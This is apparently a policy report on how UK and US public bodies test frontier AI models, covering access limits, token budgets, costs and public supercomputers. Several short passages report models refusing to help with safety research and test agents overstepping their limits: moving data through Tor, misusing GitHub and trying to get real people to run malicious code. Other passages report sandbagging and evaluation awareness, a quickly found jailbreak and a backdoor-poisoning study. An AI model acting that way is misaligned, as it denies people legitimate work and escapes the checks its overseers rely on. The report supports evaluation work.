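A tester who sees only a model's outputs can try just a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. The tester could also miss sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on a test. The model still scored 99.6%, which looks like honest behaviour. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested, and in some it identified the test as one for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo could not be sure that the model would behave the same way when it did not suspect a test.

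A tester with access to a model's internals could examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have helped uncover harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with this kind of full access.

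An outside tester without the model's weights has no real substitute for examining its internals. It can ask to see the model's reasoning, or train the model further through the developer's interface, which sometimes brings out abilities that prompting does not. Even a tester with the weights can't predict what a model will do just by inspecting them. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 and reported no tests of its internals, so lack of access isn't the only reason governments run so few such tests.

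### When access stops

Testers often get little time. The AI Security Institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice for developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A week is barely enough to run, check and write up the lightest kind of test the institute described in 2024.

AISI's test of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 was similarly brief. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on 9 June that he and a colleague had found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes also got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Davies called this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack.

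Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that the order included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers.

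The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned the next day with nationality checks, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, according to SC Media UK.

The order probably cut off AISI's access to the models, though neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether it did. The order's wording covered AISI's British staff, and UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* describes a suspension with no exemption for allied nations. Anthropic could hardly have kept the institute's account open without permission from the US government. AISI had Mythos 5 at some point in 2026, since it later investigated an unsanctioned attack by the model during a test, but that does not show whether it had access during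 those 19 days.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar US organisations had received it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had promised "designated government partners" more access before release, as UC Today reported, but it is unclear who designates them. AISI did publish tests of another new American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September, though it may have had to wait for the model's release to test it.

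A tester has no technical way to check whether its access will last. It can only judge by the agreement and the developer's record, but in June the developer did not make the decision. A British law requiring access would not have solved this, because Anthropic would have faced contradictory orders from two governments. AISI's best protection may be to do as much work as possible while it has access to a model.

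### Ways to depend less on the developer

A tester could gain more control by moving the model off the developer's servers, but this creates new security risks. Hurel and colleagues rated these risks for different kinds of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "medium" means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route. The table gives some of their ratings.

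| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering | Accidental leak | Stolen login details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send questions and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Read weights and activations | High | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Change the weights | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Use the machines that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

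Even question-and-answer access carries a medium risk of theft, because someone can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. The risk ratings are only indicative, and they come from a Google-supported project that covered private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government regulators. A government building may be better guarded than a small research company, but it is also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

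The developer could put a separate copy of the model on another company's cloud and let the tester run it there. The tester could then insist that nobody change the model's version or settings during the test, and the developer would not need to see the questions. But the tester would have to trust the cloud company instead, and some of the largest cloud companies own stakes in the developers.

The main security drawback is that another set of machines holds the weights, which carries the high risk from stolen login details shown in the table. If the cloud company already sells access to the model, the extra risk is probably small. But this option doesn't show that the copy matches the product the developer will release. It also wouldn't have helped AISI in June, because the US order covered foreign nationals wherever the model ran.

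If a model's weights are held in a government facility, the tester has nearly the same freedom as with an open-weight model. It can keep its questions secret, study the model's internals and repeat the test years later. It can also compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. The developer would still have to show that its public product uses weights with the same hash.

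Giving the government a closed model's weights is the option with the greatest security risk. Access to the weights is rated high-risk for both theft and accidental leaks, and a thief who copies them once has the model for good. The government would also need suitable hardware and the developer's own software for running the model. CAISI might be able to arrange this for classified work. The US government seems very unlikely to let a developer send its best weights to London a few months after barring foreigners from even asking the model questions.

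Some chips can run a program in a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents even the owner of the machine cannot read. The developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave. The chip measures the software in the enclave and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. If the measurement matches the program that both sides agreed on, the developer releases the key to decrypt the weights. The tester checks the same measurement and sends encrypted questions. In principle, the tester can then run the model without being able to copy it, and the developer never sees the questions.

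The enclave can also confirm the hash of the weights, so the tester knows it is testing the same model throughout. To show that the public product uses that model, the developer would have to run the product in enclaves too, or let someone inspect its servers.

An enclave lowers the risk of theft but does not remove it. Hurel and colleagues list among the threats side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The agreed program must also limit what the tester can export, since a tester who could export activations freely might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues say the tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, so a developer could still end a test by disconnecting.

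### The developers' objection

Developers worry that every extra form of access gives thieves another way to steal from them. Even without the weights, researchers have used log-probabilities to work out valuable details of a commercial model's architecture. A tester who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even without meaning to. A malicious tester could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a real cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who are busy preparing a release.

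Charnock and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how the developer provides the access. An interface can let testers examine activations or retrain a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and testers can do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices. Other industries already use temporary accounts, background checks and escorts when they let inspectors see valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer log-probabilities, retraining and detailed information about safeguards today, and note that some have already provided parts of this.

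There is little evidence about how often testers leak anything. The closest case Hurel and colleagues give is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023 and whose full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to hand out copies, but it is much weaker evidence about the risks of an interface that never releases the weights. In 2026, AISI's own test agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which gives developers another reason for caution.

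The objection is strong when a government asks for a copy of the weights, and weaker when it asks for log-probabilities through a well-guarded interface. It hardly applies to some of the problems testers had in 2026. OpenAI could have given AISI a correctly configured version of GPT-5.5's final safeguards without revealing anything it hadn't already agreed to share.

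## How much computing a test needs: AISI's work on token budgets

A testing body has to set a token budget for each task, which affects both the cost of the test and the model's score. An agent with a small budget may fail a task because it runs out of tokens, so a tester with little money may find a model less capable than a richer tester would. In 2026 AISI published three pieces of work on how large this effect is and how to keep the cost down.

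### What a bigger budget reveals

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March, AISI and Irregular each tested models released up to November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

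Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

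AISI's *More compute, more capability* followed in July and looked beyond hacking. The technical paper behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), uses AISI's results for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Mythos Preview, on 71 hacking puzzles with five attempts each. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, no model completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

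McFadyen and colleagues also ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks. The table shows how much scores rose on average from the largest budget testers usually allow to the cap in this study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
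| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens did improve performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even with about 600 times the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

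Other evidence also suggests that extra tokens can stop improving results. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that train other models. On a hard mathematics benchmark, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, a difference that could easily be luck. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

The scoring in AISI's study was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough. In half of the attempts on the five other benchmarks, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but much less realistic for expert questions.

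A tester can also split the same token budget across several shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts had a 61% chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget made little difference on average and lowered the scores of three of the newer models.

A score is therefore hard to interpret without the budget and the rules, but 42 of the 61 published test descriptions that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed gave no token limit. Stated limits can also mislead, because testers count tokens differently. AISI counts every token equally, while CAISI gives less weight to tokens the model reads, so CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens for GLM-5.2 could allow about 20 million by AISI's count.

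### How fast models seem to improve

AISI also uses its hacking tasks to track progress. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

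Raising the cap to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14, according to AISI. The higher cap also made the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper. The Decoder gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the large budget and 67 to 91 days with the small one. Both doubling times are shorter than 4.7 months because they cover only recent models, which exceeded the earlier trend. At the midpoint of each range, the horizon grows about 25-fold in a year with the small budget and about 275-fold with the large one.

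A fixed cap has this effect because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the time humans took on each task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. Token use grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1. If tokens were the only obstacle, 20 times the budget would allow tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so either models also fail long tasks for other reasons or the test can't measure the full gain.

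The test is less reliable for horizons this long. When AISI described its tasks earlier in the year, the longest took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon probably involves some extrapolation. AISI had also found that without the low cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon, so it kept the cap as a deliberate handicap in order to compare models. The statistical method it used in July produces an estimate even when a model solves nearly every task, but that estimate then depends partly on the method's assumptions. It seems safe to conclude that the low cap hid some of the progress, but not that the true doubling time is 40 to 50 days.

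### What one test costs

The cost of running a test is roughly:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

AISI's cost estimates for a simulated attack average $0.85 per million tokens on Opus 4.6 and $0.46 on GLM-5.2. These averages are low because developers usually charge less for text that the agent rereads. The table uses them to estimate the cost of five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, assuming that every attempt uses its whole token budget.

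| | Cap of 2.5 million tokens | Cap of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 355 | 355 |
| Total tokens | 0.89 billion | 17.75 billion |
| Cost with Opus 4.6 | $754 | $15,088 |
| Cost with GLM-5.2 | $408 | $8,165 |

The larger budget should cost less than the table shows, because an agent stops once it finds the flag. In the March study, attempts with a cap of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, 355 attempts would cost $3,550. The smaller budget may cost a little more than the table shows, since short attempts involve less rereading.

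These are modest sums for a government, but they grow quickly as tasks get longer. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. At Opus 4.6's price, that would cost $850 per attempt, or about $300,000 for 355 attempts with a single model. Testers already economise on repeats. On The Last Ones, AISI ran Opus 4.5 and two other older models an average of 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, so the results are less precise at the larger budget, where models do better.

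### Stopping early

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool for Inspect that ends a test once the score is precise enough. Testers normally decide in advance how many times to repeat each task. Optstop instead regularly recalculates a credible interval, the range that should contain the model's true score with 97% probability. It stops testing when this range is narrower than the tester's target, or when further attempts no longer narrow it much. A target width of 5 points means a margin of 2.5 points either way. The tool applies these rules to single tasks and to the whole test.

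Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. Every attempt ran to the end, so Pilditch could compare the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The two scores differed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most, on a 100-point scale.

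The savings are smaller when the tester planned fewer attempts. With 100 tasks and five attempts each, optstop skipped 52% of the attempts on one pass/fail test and 46% on another. Skipping half the attempts would reduce the $15,088 bill above to about $7,500. But the models scored 90% or more on both tests, and scores near 0% or 100% take fewer attempts to estimate precisely. In the setting where a model got about half the answers right, optstop needed 815 attempts, more than twice the 355 in our example, so the tool might save very little there.

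A tester can save more by accepting a larger margin of error. At 10 points either way, the same two pass/fail tests needed only 63 and 24 of their 500 attempts. That would cut the bill by around nine-tenths, but a 10-point margin is too wide to separate many leading models. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, also favours adjusting the number of attempts, because ranking models takes a different amount of data from choosing one. These margins may also understate the error. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true score 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

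Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because even one success may be what a government most needs to know about. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it runs more attempts. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, optstop without this safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it ran 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The simulation applied the safeguard to any rate below 10%, so the default threshold of 1% may protect less well.

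The tool reduces the number of attempts but doesn't shorten them. Pilditch tested it on exam questions and writing tasks, where each attempt takes little compute, and not on agents. It would cut almost nothing from The Last Ones, with ten attempts at a single task. AISI is also working on ways to predict a model's score at a large budget from runs with smaller budgets, which could save much more compute on long tasks.

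### Paying per token or running GPUs

A testing body usually has to pay the developer's price for a closed model's tokens, unless the developer gives it free access. It can run an open-weight model on its own GPUs. Those GPUs cost nearly as much when idle as when in use, so they are cheaper than paying per token only if the testing body keeps them busy.

If a server with eight H200s, enough for GLM-5.2, costs $24 an hour to rent, a 30-day month costs about $17,300. At $0.46 per million tokens, that would buy 37.6 billion tokens, enough for slightly more than two of the 50-million-token tests in the table. A testing body that runs one such test a month would spend less by paying per token. One that runs several could save money by renting the server, if the server can process the tokens fast enough. Two tests a month would require it to process about 14,000 tokens a second continuously, though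 most of those tokens are repeats that need little computation.

Buying the server can be cheaper over several years than renting it, but only if it is used steadily, and the owner also has to pay for electricity and maintenance. The calculation is different for a testing body with a claim on a public supercomputer, as AISI has, because the government has already paid for the GPUs.

### Would an attacker spend this much?

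A test with an almost unlimited budget might reveal an attack that nobody would pay for. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a small budget, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again with a very large one, because money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that it was lowest at a budget between the two. A government worried about ordinary criminals should probably pay most attention to results near that budget, but a hostile state might spend far more.

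For now, though, ordinary criminals can afford even AISI's large token budgets. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens for each of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, one of which succeeded. At Opus 4.6's price, ten attempts that used the full limit would cost $850. When AISI used models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, it found a real attack path for less than £150 in tokens.

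AISI adds that as tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford what only rich attackers can do today. GLM-5.2, for example, roughly matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on short hacking tasks and costs about half as much per token. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a budget that seems extravagant in one test may be ordinary a year or two later.

Cheaper tokens won't help an attacker who gets caught, however. A model can use 100 million tokens trying one thing after another on the undefended network in The Last Ones, but each failed attempt on a real network gives the defenders another chance to notice. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which should show how many tokens an attacker could use before being caught.

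## Isambard-AI: a national supercomputer and the UK institute's claim on it

The British government has promised AISI a share of Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful supercomputer, so AISI may not have to rent GPUs. The machine is easily large enough to run any open-weight model AISI has tested so far, but it is less clear whether AISI uses it to run them.

### The machine

Isambard-AI stands in a car park on the edge of Bristol, inside what look like four large shipping containers. It has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 GPU with an ordinary processor. The University of Bristol runs the machine and the government pays for it.

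In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, who worked on the project, recall that in July 2023 government officials began asking who could host a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol proposed 3,000 GPUs. The officials then asked for as many as the site's 5-megawatt power supply could support, which was 5,448. The government announced the project shortly before the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and made AI safety one of the priority areas for research on the machine.

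The first 168 chips arrived in March 2024. The team expected the other 5,280 to be in use by the end of that year, but the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* dates the full system to mid-2025, with users from August. Even with the delay, the project took less than two years, while a supercomputer of this size usually takes three to five.

The hardware cost more than £200 million. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues estimate that electricity and staff bring the total to more than £300 million over five or six years, or at least £50–60 million a year. The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year, so it could hardly have paid for such a machine itself.

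Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's set of public supercomputers for AI. The other original part was Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, in Dawn's place.

### Who gets time on it

The government allocates time on the machine in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour). The table shows the main ways for outsiders to get access in 2026. It draws on the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and *AI open access call*, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

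| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing their code | Up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 |
| Innovator (closed in January) | Larger research and development projects | 50,000–150,000 |
| AI open access call (closed in July) | Ambitious projects in priority sciences | 50,000–1.4 million |
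| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by a £500 million government fund | Up to 1 million |

The open access call offered about 8 million GPU-hours. Applicants had to review up to five of each other's proposals, and a partial lottery helped decide among the strong ones. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that demand has exceeded the machine's capacity in every call so far, and that about 1,000 projects and 4,000 people used it in its first year.

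AISI doesn't have to compete in these calls. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees dedicated capacity to AISI and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the start-up fund, and lets each decide how to use its own share.

### What "priority access" means

On its website, AISI advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". This figure is the value of a national programme that AISI shares with thousands of other users, and AISI cannot spend the money on anything else.

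Much of that computing also doesn't exist yet. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. The exascale programme is presumably the supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, for which the government has set aside up to £750 million.

The promise's practical value depends on how many GPUs AISI can use and how soon it can get them. The government does not appear to have published either figure. Sovereign AI has the same guarantee, so AISI is not the only user with priority.

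The rules of the open access call give some idea of how priority could work. The department in charge and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, can pause a project to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", but promise as much notice as possible. According to the roadmap, the government will also use the AIRR to respond to security emergencies. It is not clear that the release of a new AI model would count as one.

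### What AISI has run there

The clearest case is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with up to 13 billion parameters to see how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, and found that about 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes. They thank the Isambard-AI team, but also say they used Baskerville, a smaller machine in Birmingham, to train and evaluate one family of the models.

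AISI also has links to work by Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group in Cambridge. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included stories about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding stories about well-behaved AI made the models choose the misaligned option less often, down from 45% of the time to 9%. One of the researchers worked at AISI, but the paper's acknowledgements list the Bristol centre as the source of the computing, so it may not have come out of AISI's share.

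A later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), does thank AISI for access to Isambard-AI. So AISI gives some of its capacity to outside researchers, as the roadmap allows.

All three projects trained relatively small models for research. None of them tested what a frontier model can do.

AISI's best-known alignment test of 2026 does not show it using Isambard-AI either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research when asked to help with it. It found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. All of these models are closed, including the separate copy of Sonnet 4.5 that played the user and simulated the tools, so AISI cannot have run them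 on Isambard-AI, which the study never mentions. AISI could have used Isambard-AI to run the software that passes messages between the models, but that software needs no GPUs.

No public source appears to show AISI testing a leading open-weight model on Isambard-AI, or to give the number of GPU-hours AISI has used. The roadmap sets out a plan for AISI to use its capacity to evaluate models and probe their safeguards. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro outside their developers' services, possibly on Isambard-AI or a commercial cloud.

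AISI may have security reasons for not naming the hardware used in a particular test. Publishing a yearly total of GPU-hours seems less likely to do harm, and it would show whether the promised priority access has given AISI much computing time.

### How much of the machine a test would need

If every GPU ran all year, Isambard-AI would provide 5,448 × 8,760 = 47.7 million GPU-hours. Maintenance and faults reduce this somewhat.

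Each GPU has 96 GB of fast memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). Eight of them could only just hold GLM-5.2's 750 GB, with almost no room for the text the model is processing. The machine groups its GPUs into servers of four, so a more realistic minimum is three servers, or 12 GPUs. (The university gives the memory of each server as 864 GB, but more than half of that belongs to the ordinary processors and is much slower.)

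The table shows what it would take to keep one copy of a model running all year, using the fewest whole servers that leave at least 300 GB free.

| Model | Size of the weights | GPUs | GPU-hours per year | Share of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 750 GB | 12 | 105,120 | 0.22% |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,560 GB | 20 | 175,200 | 0.37% |
| Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter | 2,800 GB | 36 | 315,360 | 0.66% |

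One copy might be too slow for thousands of test attempts, but ten copies of GLM-5.2 would use only 120 GPUs, or 2.2% of the machine. Running them for three weeks, about as long as CAISI spent testing the model, would take 60,480 GPU-hours. If Isambard-AI costs £300 million over its lifetime and is always busy, each GPU-hour costs a little over £1, so the computing for the test would cost roughly £70,000.

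Even a newcomer with a Gateway project's 10,000 GPU-hours could keep one copy of GLM-5.2 running for almost five weeks. Training uses much more compute. Each of Geodesic's training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours and produced a model less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2.

So the number of chips probably doesn't limit AISI's tests of open-weight models. AISI still has to get the GPUs on the day it needs them, keep the test secure, and find staff who can make a model run properly across several servers. More chips would not help with closed models either. Even with all of Isambard-AI to itself on 1 September 2026, AISI could not have tested Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch.

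AISI could use more of the machine if it wanted to train an open-weight model further, for example to remove its refusals or to see whether training brings out hidden abilities. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores several extra numbers for each one. For GLM-5.2 that comes to 12,000 GB, or at least 125 GPUs, though methods that change only a small part of the model need less memory. A public supercomputer suits this work because training depends on fast connections between many chips.

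### Dangerous tests on a shared machine

Researchers usually submit supercomputer jobs to a queue and wait for enough servers to become free. This suits a training run, but not a test that has to start within days of a model's release and keep the model loaded for weeks to answer thousands of requests as they come in. AISI could reserve a few dozen GPUs permanently, but other researchers would then have to wait even when those GPUs were idle.

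The government's roadmap favours supercomputers for training, and cloud computing for inference and sudden peaks in demand. Testing open-weight models is mostly inference and comes in bursts, so by this reasoning much of it belongs in the cloud. AISI can afford to rent cloud servers. Two servers with eight H200s each are enough for Kimi K3. At $24 an hour per server, they would cost about $420,000 for a full year, well under 1% of AISI's budget.

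Secret material is a bigger obstacle. The British government classifies sensitive information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), which describes the security design of Bristol's machines, states that only the Official tier applies to them. AISI would need other hardware for any test that used secret knowledge about weapons.

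For less sensitive tests, Isambard-AI may be about as safe as a commercial cloud, where AISI would also share a data centre with other users. Isambard-AI's designers planned for state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies, and required strong authentication and time-limited access. But AISI would still have to trust the university's administrators with its questions and results.

The model being tested may also cause trouble. IT Brief UK reported that when AISI's test agents took unsanctioned action in 2026, security monitoring first picked up unusual data transfers through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. One agent had used GitHub, a website for sharing code, in ways that broke the test's limits. There were also attempts to persuade real people to run malicious code. AISI found that it had set up some runs incorrectly, but said this did not fully explain what the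 agents did.

An agent that escaped its sandbox on Isambard-AI would be on the same machine as projects that use NHS patient data. The risk is much smaller if AISI runs only the model there and puts the sandboxes on separate, isolated computers, because the supercomputer would then produce text but never carry out the agent's commands. Someone would have to approve the connection between the two, and AISI would have to guard it.

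Splitting the test in this way would also avoid a compatibility problem. The ordinary processors in Isambard-AI use a design from the British company Arm, while many hacking puzzles probably contain programs built for Intel and AMD processors. AISI would have to rebuild or emulate those programs to run them on Isambard-AI, which could change the puzzles.

### Suppliers and expansion

All the GPUs in Isambard-AI, and the processors attached to them, come from Nvidia. The government says it wants a range of suppliers, and Zenith is a step towards that. *Placing the Control Plane* (2026), a paper whose authors used both machines, says in its acknowledgements that Dell and AMD helped to deliver Zenith. AISI would probably have to adapt some software to run the same tests on AMD's chips.

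Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American, however, so buying from all three doesn't protect Britain against US export restrictions. These could delay the next machine or make spare parts hard to get, but they couldn't easily stop AISI from using chips already in Bristol to run weights it had already downloaded. By contrast, a single order in June 2026 shut off two of Anthropic's models.

The government plans to spend more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 exaflops. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, counted here at the low precision that AI uses.) Little of this growth was visible by April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, listed the same number of chips for Isambard-AI and Dawn as at their launch the previous July. Zenith has since joined the AIRR. Annual spending is not expected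 to pass £300 million until 2029, so much of the new capacity will probably come late in the decade.

The Edinburgh supercomputer is behind schedule. The roadmap planned for it to start in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will host it, was still buying the machine in autumn 2026 and hoped to open it to users in the first quarter of 2028. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, recalls that the Labour government and its predecessor argued at length over whether the money had ever been allocated. He also reports that the government has published its first evaluation of the AIRR, by the consultants London Economics.

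Cloud computing, the cheapest part of the expansion, may be the most useful for AISI's tests of open-weight models. In the roadmap, the government promised to buy it alongside the new supercomputers, and in July 2026 it added a call for cloud access to the AIRR's web page. If AISI's guarantee also covers the cloud, AISI could get a few dozen recent GPUs at short notice without taking any from the researchers in Bristol.

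## The NAIRR pilot: US public compute built for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main US program for giving researchers public compute. It lets academics, students and some small companies use computers, data and AI models that belong to universities, federal agencies and private companies, whereas Isambard-AI is a single machine. NAIRR does not appear to reserve any of these resources for CAISI.

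### From a task force to an operations centre

A 2020 law required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic research, to form a task force with the White House science office. Its 12 expert members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. In its final report, the task force proposed the NAIRR as a way to support AI innovation across the country and make AI more trustworthy (NAIRR Task Force, 2023).

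NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF kept it going and is now making it permanent (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, less than CAISI's budget, and it pays for a web portal, user support and coordination rather than new computers.

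NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024. Bruch's figure of about 900 also includes educators. By reported value, the companies have contributed more than NSF. When the pilot had made about 340 awards, UIDP, an association of universities and companies, reported that NSF had invested $30 million and that companies were giving another $80 million a year in kind. But donated computing is hard to value, because a company's list price can be well above what the computing costs it.

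NAIRR still has no dedicated law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) would establish it permanently and make the "testing, benchmarking, and evaluation" of AI systems one of its four purposes. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026, but it does not appear to have passed Congress.

### The government's machines

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first six computing systems had the power of about 5,000 H100 GPUs. But Summit, a Department of Energy supercomputer due to shut down that October, provided 87.5% of that. The other five systems together provided the equivalent of about 625 H100s.

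Newer machines have since made up part of the loss. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, list five government-funded systems with H100s or the closely related chips used in Isambard-AI:

| System | Host | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
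| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |

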